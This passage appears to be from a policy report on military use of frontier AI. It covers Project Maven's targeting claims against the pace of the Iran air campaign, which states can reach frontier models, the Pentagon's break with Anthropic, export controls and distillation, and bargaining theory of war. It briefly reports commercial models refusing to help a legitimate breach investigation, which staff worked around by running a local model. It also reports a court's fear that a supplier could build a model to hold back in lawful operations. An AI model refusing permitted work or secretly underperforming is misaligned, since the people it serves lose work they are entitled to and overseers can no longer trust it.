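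An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which develops Maven's image recognition, told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Manson repeated the claim to GZERO Media as daily totals, saying Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. No public document explains how either figure was measured. The Pentagon has been moving its classified work off Claude since a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, so any such gain now depends on how well other companies' models do the same job.

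### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known result comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff to draw on when it handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In the exercises, soldiers practise the whole kill chain, first in simulations and finally with live rounds against practice targets. Developers work alongside them and revise the software in 90-day cycles.

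Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise, to learn how the army and at least 21 companies had built the system. Many of the people interviewed had helped to build it. Probasco left out details of the system's performance because the military was using it, so the comparison does not include the number of targets, the time per target or an error rate.

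The 2003 staff also had a harder job, because they worked during a war, with civilians near the targets and hundreds of aircraft to keep apart, while the corps aimed at practice targets. The figure of 2,000 seems to cover the whole air headquarters, where most people did other work. The US Air Force's tally of the 2003 campaign, *Operation Iraqi Freedom: By the Numbers*, lists about 840 urgent or mobile targets in the first month, or 27 a day. If Scarlet Dragon matched that workload, each of its 20 people handled one or two targets a day. That would still be a remarkable saving in staff, and it is the best evidence there is for Maven, but 27 targets a day is far fewer than a thousand.

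An officer told C4ISRNET in 2024 that the corps could pass a target in under one minute. One would expect this sort of gain from replacing phone calls and retyped coordinates with a single program.

The claimed tenfold and then fivefold gains are harder to accept if they refer to strikes. If image recognition raised capacity tenfold to 1,000 targets a day, American forces could manage only 100 a day before it. But Fresh Air's host described the first day in Iran as nearly double the scale of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war, which implies more than 500 targets in 2003 without Maven. The air force counted 29,199 bombs and missiles in the first month of the 2003 campaign. At around 1.5 for each target, the average given in CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*, that makes roughly 19,500 targets, or more than 600 a day.

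Pilots and ground controllers found many of those targets themselves as they attacked Iraqi units ahead of the advancing army, and the air force may have counted targets differently then. The tenfold claim may be narrower, referring to something such as the number of new targets a headquarters can find, check and hand over in a day. In that sense it is plausible, but it does not mean ten times as many strikes.

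### The strike rate over Iran

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and nearly 2,000 within 100 hours, so the daily rate had fallen by about two-thirds by the second day. The rate rose between days seven and ten, then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March and about 13,000 by the April ceasefire, after 38 days of bombing.

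Over the whole campaign this averages about 340 targets a day, or 7 percent of the claimed capacity of 5,000, and even the first day reached only a fifth of that capacity. At full capacity, American forces would have gone through all 13,000 targets in under three days. The language model may well have raised the number of targets staff could process, but the air campaign did not use the extra capacity.

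Officials and journalists quote the first-day figure most, but it is probably the worst guide to what AI contributed. American forces were working from a target list that Central Command had kept for a long time, and staff had found and checked most of the buildings, radars and airfields on it before the war began. Software could help with the large scheduling job of assigning a thousand known targets to the right aircraft and missiles, but it did not have to find those targets that morning.

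Israel's record also counts against giving Maven most of the credit. The Israeli air force hit over 750 targets in the same 24 hours, and CSIS estimates that it struck more than half of the 15,000 targets the two countries had hit by day 14. Israel has its own targeting software, so the comparison doesn't test war without AI. But Israel is much smaller and kept up a higher rate with different tools, which suggests that years of preparation and the number of available aircraft matter more than any one program.

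### What limits the pace once software does not

A strike needs a checked target, a weapon, something to carry the weapon and a person to approve the strike. The scarcest of these limits how fast a force can strike, so adding more of the others doesn't speed it up.

Long-range missiles were scarce in the first days. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that American forces fired about 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first month, against 288 in the whole 1991 Gulf War. The 850 missiles cost about $3 billion in total, at around $3.5 million each, and can have hit only a small share of the targets. CSIS thinks commanders slowed the strikes after the first day partly to save these missiles. The rate rose again in the second week, once American aircraft had destroyed enough of Iran's air defences to fly over much of the country and drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each. The rise therefore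 came from control of the air, which the United States has won in every war against a weaker state since 1991.

The British think tank RUSI counted over 5,000 munitions in the first 96 hours and over 11,000 in 16 days, and argued that the coalition's ability to reload decides how long it can keep fighting. RUSI's count is lower than the official number of targets at about the same date, so either RUSI left out some weapons or officials counted targets generously. Because these basic counts disagree, any precise estimate of how much one cause contributed to the strike rate is doubtful.

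Aircraft and crews were the next limit. CSIS writes that after day ten the planes needed maintenance and the crews needed rest, so the campaign settled at a pace they could sustain.

Checked targets probably ran short at about the same time. Once the prepared list had been used up, staff had to identify each new target, confirm it and plan the attack. Image recognition helps most with identifying targets. On 11 March, with 5,500 targets struck, President Trump said there was "practically nothing left to target", as DefenseScoop reported. American forces then struck another 7,500. They may have found better targets later, or lowered their standard for what was worth bombing. The number of targets struck doesn't show which, because a missile factory and an empty guard post each count as one.

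Flight time similarly limits the speed of a single strike. The 2003 strike aimed at Saddam Hussein took an hour, and 48 minutes passed before the bomber turned toward the target. If software had made those first 48 minutes ten times faster, the strike would have taken about 17 minutes. A further fivefold gain would have cut it to about 13, because the bomber still needed 12 minutes to reach the target. The first improvement could be enough to catch a missile truck that stays outside its tunnel for half an hour, but the second would rarely matter. Neither would help against a truck that hides again after ten minutes unless an aircraft were already overhead.

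Pentagon officials now describe the problem in similar terms. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, called the 13,000 targets in 38 days "AI at scale". He then asked whether supply chains could support that for months or years, and said the department had underestimated how long wars would last, Harper reports. The software could produce the next day's targets, but according to Croxton, the Iran war exposed how little the Pentagon knew about what munitions it would have 90 days later.

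### How many seconds for each target?

The time people have to consider each target depends on how many people are working as well as on the rate of strikes. A force that strikes 500 targets a day, around the clock, strikes one every 173 seconds on average. If 20 people are working on different targets at any time, each has about 58 minutes per target. This is a first check on the argument, often made by critics of AI targeting, that it leaves people no time to think.

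| Pace | One target every | Time each, if 20 people work in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign average, about 340 a day | 253 seconds | 84 minutes |
| 500 a day | 173 seconds | 58 minutes |
| First day, 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Claimed capacity, 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Army goal, 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

The last row has caused confusion. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope Maven will one day let a unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour. Vision of Humanity converts this to one decision every 3.6 seconds and suggests that Admiral Cooper's remark about processes that now take seconds seems to confirm that American forces have reached that rate. But Cooper was talking about how fast software sifts data. At 1,000 decisions an hour, American forces would have dealt with every target of the 38-day campaign in 13 hours. The 3.6 seconds is also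 the gap between decisions across the whole unit. If 20 people were deciding in parallel, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is still very little time for a decision to kill.

The table makes the situation look better than it is. Staff have to review the candidates they reject as well as those they approve. If they looked at ten for each one struck, 500 strikes a day would leave each of the 20 people under six minutes per candidate. Targets also arrive in bunches, and a moving one may be gone in minutes. Some jobs can't be shared, so a lone lawyer or commander who has to see every strike would get 173 seconds for each, even without sleeping.

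Even so, the arithmetic suggests that the pace over Iran did not by itself force anyone to approve strikes in seconds. Habit may be the greater danger. An army targeter who had started out sceptical told Manson that he ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the software had picked them. One of the Israeli officers who spent twenty seconds on each Lavender target reviewed dozens a day. Even sixty targets would take only 20 minutes at that speed, so although he may have had other work, volume alone doesn't explain the haste. His unit had decided, or had assumed, that the machine's answer needed no more checking than that.

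### Seeing more, and the data that stays out of reach

The gain in surveillance may outlast the gain in strikes, because a state can watch an opponent for years without depleting its supplies. Satellite images that once took hours to reach users now arrive within minutes with detections already marked, according to Croxton. Before Maven, the army staff who direct artillery had no easy access to satellite images. People also used to have to watch drone video all day, and Manson told Bateman of one case in which five people did so and still missed a great deal.

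Detecting more objects does not always help a force tell which ones are threats. In October 2019, American special forces raided the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most surveillance was on the building, and Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle nearby that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, the men inside were farm workers on their way home from an olive press, and two of them died. The US military rejected his account (Shabibi 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The software correctly detected the vehicle, but this did not show whether the people in it were a threat, and more cameras would not necessarily have shown that either.

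Limited access to data is an obstacle to wider use of AI in headquarters. In a 2026 study, Georgetown's CSET, which also published Probasco's report, examined two jobs other than finding targets. These were resupplying artillery units with ammunition and running the 72-hour cycle in which an air headquarters plans each day's flights. In both cases the researchers concluded that access to data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the data sits with individual units, in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets that nobody else uses, and an AI model can't plan the delivery of shells that appear only in one battalion's file. This finding is firmer than CSET's claim that AI could shorten the planning cycle, because it describes how units keep their records now, while the claim is a forecast.

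Computing power is also a constraint. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, and he was asking Congress to fund secure ones. Most of what frontier AI adds to a strong state's forces therefore depends on what the state has to build around the model. An army that obtained the same language model would still have to find and connect its own 179 feeds, clear people to see them, and have satellites and drones to supply the data.

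### Why nobody can separate AI's share

The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment when Pigman asked about Maven's performance in Iran. Pigman wrote that one can assume it played a central role in the pace of strikes, which is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess given how many officers use the system. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided also remains secret, according to Shabibi.

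Comparing the periods before and after Maven's arrival doesn't show what effect it had. In Somalia, the monitoring group Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of the country an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes there. That change could explain anywhere from none to all of the increase. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Shabibi's article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in civilian harm across enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

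AI's contribution is even harder to isolate in the Iran war, because Maven, the language model, a prepared target list, a large force of aircraft and a weak air defence were all present from the first day, leaving no earlier stretch of the war to serve as a baseline. In March 2026 a colonel told Janes that the US Marine Corps would not use Claude in its version of Maven. If other units kept using it during the war, Pentagon analysts could compare how long Marines and those units took to prepare and check similar targets, though the comparison would be partial because Marines do different work from an air headquarters. Nobody has published such a comparison, and no public study isolates AI's share of the strike rate.

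## Who can use frontier AI for war, and who is shut out?

The US government cut ties with Anthropic, which supplied the language model in Maven, the day before the Iran war started. American forces kept fighting and moved to other companies' models over the following months. Few other armies could have done that, because few have even one frontier model cleared for secret work. Frontier AI access means that a state's forces can, in practice, use the most capable models, including on secret networks and with military data. A state can have one kind of access but lack another.

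### Four kinds of access

The easiest way to get access to a frontier model is through its public service, which anyone with an account can use if the company serves their country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not serve China, Russia or Iran. Even where the service is available, it gives an army limited help, because each question goes to the company's computers and the model may refuse to answer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in at its own systems. Commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so the staff finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model they ran on their own machines.

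Staff who handle secrets need a copy of the model on a closed network, and governments are slow to approve one. Anthropic waited 18 months for its Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work with looser rules than the commercial one. Once it was running, Anthropic could not access it or see how the military used it.

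A model on a secret network is of little use for targeting until engineers connect it to the army's own data, as Palantir did with Maven's feeds. Many Pentagon staff lack that connection even for routine work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer as in four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, or use AI inside an inbox on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work.

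The hardest kind of access to get is having enough chips to run a model without any company's help, or to train one. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which anyone can download, needs 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as a good laptop has. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of twenty Nvidia H200 chips, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to run the model. Training a model of that size takes thousands of chips.

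### Where states stand

The entries for China, Russia and Iran in this table are partly inference, because their armies publish little.

| State | Public service | On secret networks | Joined to military data | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Several companies' models | Yes, in Maven | More than any other state |
| NATO allies | Yes | Mostly through American suppliers | Partly, in NATO's version of Maven | Some, often rented from American firms |
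| China | Its own | Its own | Probably, to an unknown extent | Many, but short of the best |
| Ukraine | Yes | Little public evidence | Rich battlefield data, mostly with small models | Few |
| Russia | By workaround | Its own or downloaded models | To some extent | Few |
| Iran | By workaround | Downloaded models at best | Little public evidence | Few |
| Poorer states | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | Almost none |

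NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in 2025 for its operational headquarters. The purchase gave members a system that the United States had spent eight years building, but they now depend on an American company and on the US government's continued permission.

China is the only rival of the United States with strong models of its own, but its army has also used American ones. In 2024, researchers from the army's Academy of Military Science and other institutes described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's downloadable Llama model, although Meta's licence forbade military use. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) also describes Zhousidun, a set of labelled images assembled in China for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers.

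Ukraine can use Western services, and few armies have as much recent battlefield data. Gupta and Reddie point out that the models its forces deploy in large numbers are roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. They run on the Nvidia Jetson Orin, the same computer that Russia's V2U drone uses. Export rules aimed at frontier models barely restrict such small models.

Iran's exclusion from American AI services is incomplete. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards had used ChatGPT to research industrial controllers. Such access helps hackers, but a military targeting staff would be unwise to enter its radar tracks into a website run by its enemy's suppliers.

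Most poorer states can open an account with a frontier AI provider but can do little more. Gupta and Reddie argue that rules based on computing power push these states into renting software from rich countries. China is courting the same governments with open models and training, both promised in its 2025 plan for global AI governance. A small army that rents the software or accepts China's offer gets a tool it could not have built, but it usually lacks the engineers to modify it.

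### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Companies used to set stricter limits on military use. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in February 2025. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use in January 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person deciding.

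In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude in place of the company's own limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every AI contract the department signs. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those on killing without human supervision and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision and that surveillance law had not foreseen what AI makes possible. Hegseth replied that no supplier should have a veto over the department.

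At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier it fears might spy or commit sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for commandeering essential goods, to make it supply Claude without limits. The threats conflicted, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. On the 27th, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The attack on Iran began the next day.

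OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks almost immediately. It accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" wording and said the terms still barred domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. These limits resemble Anthropic's on paper, but OpenAI tied them to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets and can change. Anthropic wanted its limits to hold regardless of what the law allowed. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Since Hegseth's order covers every AI contract, Google and xAI presumably had to accept similar wording. Generals also began calling small defence AI firms, according to Stone's *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*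 (2026).

The switch took about seven months. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that Maven had switched months earlier and that about 90 percent of classified work had followed. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations, according to Belfiore's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (2026).

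Michael had written the memorandum justifying the supply chain label and Sankar sells Maven, so neither was likely to admit that performance had dropped, and neither offered measurements. Still, the Pentagon replaced its only frontier supplier in the middle of a war without visible failure. That fits the evidence that bombs, aircraft and target lists determined the pace of the campaign over Iran. It also means that one company's refusal cannot keep frontier AI from a rich state for long while rivals are willing to sell models of similar quality. Michael concluded that the department should never again rely on a single model.

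### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI. She struck down one of the two designations, as well as the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with the company.

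In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on, because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during an active war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to hold back in operations the Pentagon considered lawful. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of work done for it.

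Much of the disagreement is about which risk counts. Lin relied on the fact that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military is running it, while Katsas focused on how the company builds the model. A supplier that cannot access a running model could still influence the next version, and this is true of every company that trains models, including those that replaced Anthropic. Lin noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

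On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of civil rights lawsuits. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. A win would restore Anthropic's right to compete for Pentagon work, but the department could still choose other suppliers.

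### Export controls on models and chips

The American government can also withhold a model from other countries. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats these steps as a licensing system in practice, although the president's June 2026 order disclaims any licensing requirement.

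Commey writes that a separate presidential memorandum, also from June 2026, told American national security agencies to ensure that no vendor could disable or alter their AI systems on its own. Allied governments that rent American models would be right to want the same assurance. Either the company or Washington could cut them off, and they have much less influence over both than American agencies do.

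Controls on chips are older and have changed direction several times. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of its best AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide system that sorted countries into tiers, capped chip sales to many of them, and extended controls to the parameters of trained models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind that system. In December it approved sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 a new rule replaced the presumption of refusal for such sales with case-by-case review. The United States still requires a licence to sell restricted chips anywhere in the world to a company based in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

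Gupta and Reddie think these rules target the wrong thing, because the government never defined the military use it wanted to prevent. Controls based on computing power miss ship-recognition software and the small models on drones. They are right about those, but their argument is weaker for language models. A shortage of chips slows training and limits how many staff can use a large model at once. Chinese companies have nevertheless trained strong models on chips that the rules allowed.

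### How firm is the exclusion?

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on suitable computers, and nobody can recall the copies. The best open-weight models are Chinese. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with its 2025 estimate of six to ten months. Some of the tests used only a handful of simulated networks. Because the tests covered cyber skills, the lag in summarising intelligence reports could be shorter or longer.

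In the Iran war, any model that American staff had in Maven on 28 February 2026 had come out before that date. By this estimate, a downloadable model of similar ability would have appeared by the end of September at the latest, while the two sides were still exchanging strikes. But the American bombing campaign stopped after 38 days, much less than the estimated lag. A weaker state may get a free equivalent during a long war, but it cannot wait for one in a short war.

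A government at war could pay for the computers needed to run a model like Kimi K3. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for it, which would cost about $2 million before networking, at roughly $30,000 each. Iran fired more than 2,000 drones in the first week, worth at least $40 million. It would be harder to get the chips under sanctions, keep them running during air raids and find engineers to connect them to the country's radars. How much an army in the field gains from such a model depends mostly on whether those engineers can be found and make the connection.

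Distillation also shortens the lag. A developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. The developer doesn't need the strong model's parameters, so a company can lose much of its lead by selling access to its model. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, calls distillation a major reason the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a website where users vote between pairs of answers, shrank from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent.

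Elbaum illustrates how cheap distillation can be with a 2023 Stanford project that cost $600, against $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. This comparison understates the full cost, because the Stanford team started with Llama and tuned it on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000. Votes on chat answers are also only a rough guide to military usefulness, and better training methods explain some of China's progress. Distillation is better seen as a way to follow closely behind a model that is already on sale. It cannot copy a model that its maker keeps private, or the military data that an army adds later.

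Resold access is the third gap. Middlemen buy accounts in permitted countries and resell them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using cheap open models and illicitly resold access, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Resold access suits hackers, who need a capable model for a few days and can find another reseller when the AI company closes the account. A military headquarters needs a model that stays available through a war and that it can use without sending its questions to an American company. Resold access is nearly useless for that, so a downloaded model is the realistic choice.

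Excluded states can therefore obtain the models more easily than the other parts of a military AI system. Iran can probably obtain a language model as good as the one Maven had at the start of the war, though not the satellites, data and security-cleared staff that support it.

### Would withholding models protect an advantage?

Elbaum argues that American military strength now rests partly on having better models than China, and that public release gives this advantage away. Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place staff inside AI companies to learn about upcoming models, and that companies hold back breakthrough models from the public while the military uses them. The army would use the head start to adapt the model to fresh data from the field. The argument has some force, because outsiders cannot distill or download an unreleased model. But it assumes that a better model makes an army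 noticeably stronger, which the Iran campaign did not demonstrate.

The opposing argument is that withholding an AI model mostly delays the people with the fewest alternatives. Commey tests this with a welfare model, which adds up the benefits and harms of each policy for everyone it affects. In it, a laboratory has an AI model useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep the AI model under control, give selected defenders a head start before public release, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. The people affected are sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers who would use whatever is free, and scattered defenders. In the paper's examples, these defenders are mainly organisations that protect software, and none are states.

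If the laboratory withholds the model, adversaries and defenders look for substitutes through theft, distillation, resale or a foreign release. Each group is assumed to find one at a constant rate of λ per year, so its chance of having one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt) and its average wait is 1/λ years. The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

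The first proposition is that withholding a model gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. The second is that releasing the model benefits the slower group more, if it is equally useful to both. At the illustrative rates, 61 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute after one year without release. Publishing the model gives everyone access, which adds 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

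Neither result makes release the better policy, because release also arms the opportunists and nobody can undo it. The third proposition is that publishing can become better than control if adversaries search fast enough. This tipping point may not exist, since severe misuse can make control better at any search speed. The fourth is that the tipping point comes at a lower search speed when many independent defenders each add useful protection.

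The fifth proposition gives the chance that selected defenders finish deploying the model before adversaries find a substitute and before public release. If μ is the defenders' deployment rate, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start, the chance is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). At the illustrative μ of 2.5, which means deployment takes about five months on average, a one-year head start succeeds 70 percent of the time and a three-month one 42 percent. In the paper's example of slow deployment and fast adversaries, a one-year head start succeeds 11 percent of the time. Elbaum proposes a head start of this kind for the Pentagon, so the proposal's value depends on how quickly the department can put a new model to work. The department took about seven months to replace Claude.

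Commey also ran 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, a head start in 31 percent, control in 18 percent and nearly unrestricted release in 7 percent. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, control was best in 32 percent, almost level with publishing with safeguards. The model is useful for identifying which quantities matter, but nobody has measured the main ones.

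Commey counts a delay for the slower group as a cost because that group consists of defenders. But when the United States fights Iran, the slower group is the enemy, and Washington wants the delay. Withholding models makes more sense against a state with few chips and engineers than against China, which trains its own. It also shuts out small states that Washington is not targeting but that have a stronger neighbour. If that neighbour gets its models from China, withholding American ones widens the gap between the two.

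## Does an AI advantage make war between unequal states more likely?

A government that expects AI to make its wars short and cheap has less reason to avoid them. But war also requires the weaker government to refuse to give in, which people who think an AI advantage makes war more likely often overlook. If the weaker government recognizes the other side's advantage, it may concede and accept a worse deal without fighting. On the evidence so far, cheap force probably leads strong states to threaten more, demand more and launch more raids. It leads to more wars when the two governments misjudge each other, or when the weaker one expects that conceding will only bring more demands.

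### Demands, concessions and the room between them

Fighting destroys lives, money and buildings, so both sides would do better to settle their dispute by agreement beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops governments from doing so. In his model, two states dispute something worth 1, such as a territory. The strong state wins a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War costs the strong state c₁ and the weak state c₂, both measured as fractions of the stake.

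On average the strong state gets p − c₁ from a war, so it rejects any deal worth less than that. The weak state gets 1 − p − c₂, so it accepts any deal that gives the strong state no more than p + c₂. The settlements between these limits form a bargaining range of width c₁ + c₂, the total cost of the war. Since war always costs something, there is always a deal both states prefer to fighting.

Suppose the strong state wins with probability 0.8, and war would cost it 0.15 and its opponent 0.20. Any deal that gives the strong state between 0.65 and 1.0 of what is in dispute beats war for both. AI then raises its chance of winning to 0.9 and cuts its cost to 0.05. It now wants at least 0.85, which is much worse for the weak state, but the weak state would still rather accept than fight. If the weak state has not understood the change, however, and thinks the strong state's chance is only 0.6,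 it will concede at most 0.80, and no deal satisfies both.

| Situation | Strong state wants at least | Weak state concedes at most | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, both put the odds at 0.8 | 0.65 | 1.00 | Yes |
| No AI, weak state thinks 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 | Yes |
| AI, both put the odds at 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.00 | Yes |
| AI only improves the odds, weak state thinks 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Yes |
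| AI only cuts the cost, weak state thinks 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.80 | Yes |
| AI does both, weak state thinks 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.80 | No |

The weak state makes the same mistake in four of these rows, but only one of them ends in war. Without AI, the two governments' estimates of the odds differ by 0.2 and the joint cost of war is 0.35, so they still have room for a deal. With AI, the estimates differ by 0.3 and the joint cost falls to 0.25, which leaves no room for one. Misjudged odds cause a war only when the disagreement is larger than the joint cost of fighting, and AI can widen the disagreement while lowering the cost.

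Fearon measures these costs relative to what a state hopes to gain. A government that cares little about the stake therefore has a high c₁ even if it expects few deaths, and software that reduces its casualties will do little to make it attack a country it has no dispute with.

When war costs a strong state less, it also takes a greater risk of war, even if both sides agree on the odds of winning. Suppose the strong state knows only that the weak state's cost of war, c₂, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.20. If the strong state demands p + y, the weak state refuses when c₂ is smaller than y, which happens with probability y/0.20. Given its own cost of war, c₁, the strong state's average payoff is then p + y − y(y + c₁)/0.20, which is largest at y = (0.20 − c₁)/2. Its best demand carries a 12.5 percent risk of war if c₁ is 0.15 and a 37.5 percent risk if c₁ is 0.05.

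In the example, AI that makes victory more certain changes the terms of a deal but not the risk of war, while AI that makes war less costly triples that risk. These figures assume a made-up distribution of costs and a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, whereas real negotiators can haggle. But Fearon proved more generally that if the state making the demand does not fear war too much, and can't find out how willing the other side is to fight, its best demand usually carries some risk of war.

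Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that militarily stronger states make larger and riskier demands, so they may be no more likely than others to get their way without a fight. In 1939 Stalin demanded a naval base, islands and a new border from Finland, and hardly moved in months of talks because he thought the Finns would not dare to resist. The Finns fought, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in just over three months. Finland then ceded more territory than Stalin had first asked for.

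### What surveillance reveals, and to whom

If misjudgement causes wars, better surveillance might prevent some of them. Satellites and software that spot a mobilisation early give the defender time to prepare and the attacker less hope of surprise. The defence analysts Thomas Mahnken, Travis Sharp and Grace Kim call this deterrence by detection. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) lists it among the arguments that drones calm crises.

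This helps the side that does the watching. In the worked example, the weak state had the wrong estimate, and American satellites over Iran don't correct Iran's view of American forces. Fearon explains why the strong state can seldom solve this by telling its opponent how strong it is. Governments gain by exaggerating their strength, so rivals discount what they hear, and some advantages vanish once the other side knows about them.

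His main example is the war of 1904 between Japan and Russia, which Japan started and won. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought Russia would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Much of the difference came from Japan's better intelligence about Russian forces in the Far East. Japan could not share this intelligence without helping Russia correct the weaknesses Japan had found.

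Military software is a similar sort of advantage because a government can't show it off to a rival the way it can sail an aircraft carrier past the rival's coast. If American officials told Iran which radio habits gave away its missile trucks, the crews would change those habits within days. The officials can only assert that the software is good, and they would say the same if it were bad.

Even the state that owns a military AI system may not know how well it will work in war. The United States learned how badly Maven coped with Ukrainian snow only because Ukraine was at war. A strong state may therefore overrate its software while its opponent underrates it, which widens their disagreement about how a war would go. Surveillance probably reduces errors about the number of troops and launchers, but it is a poor guide to how long a population will put up with bombing. The weaker side does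 little of the surveillance, so secrecy about its opponent's AI seems likely to affect its judgment more than the extra cameras do.

### Fighting before the gap widens

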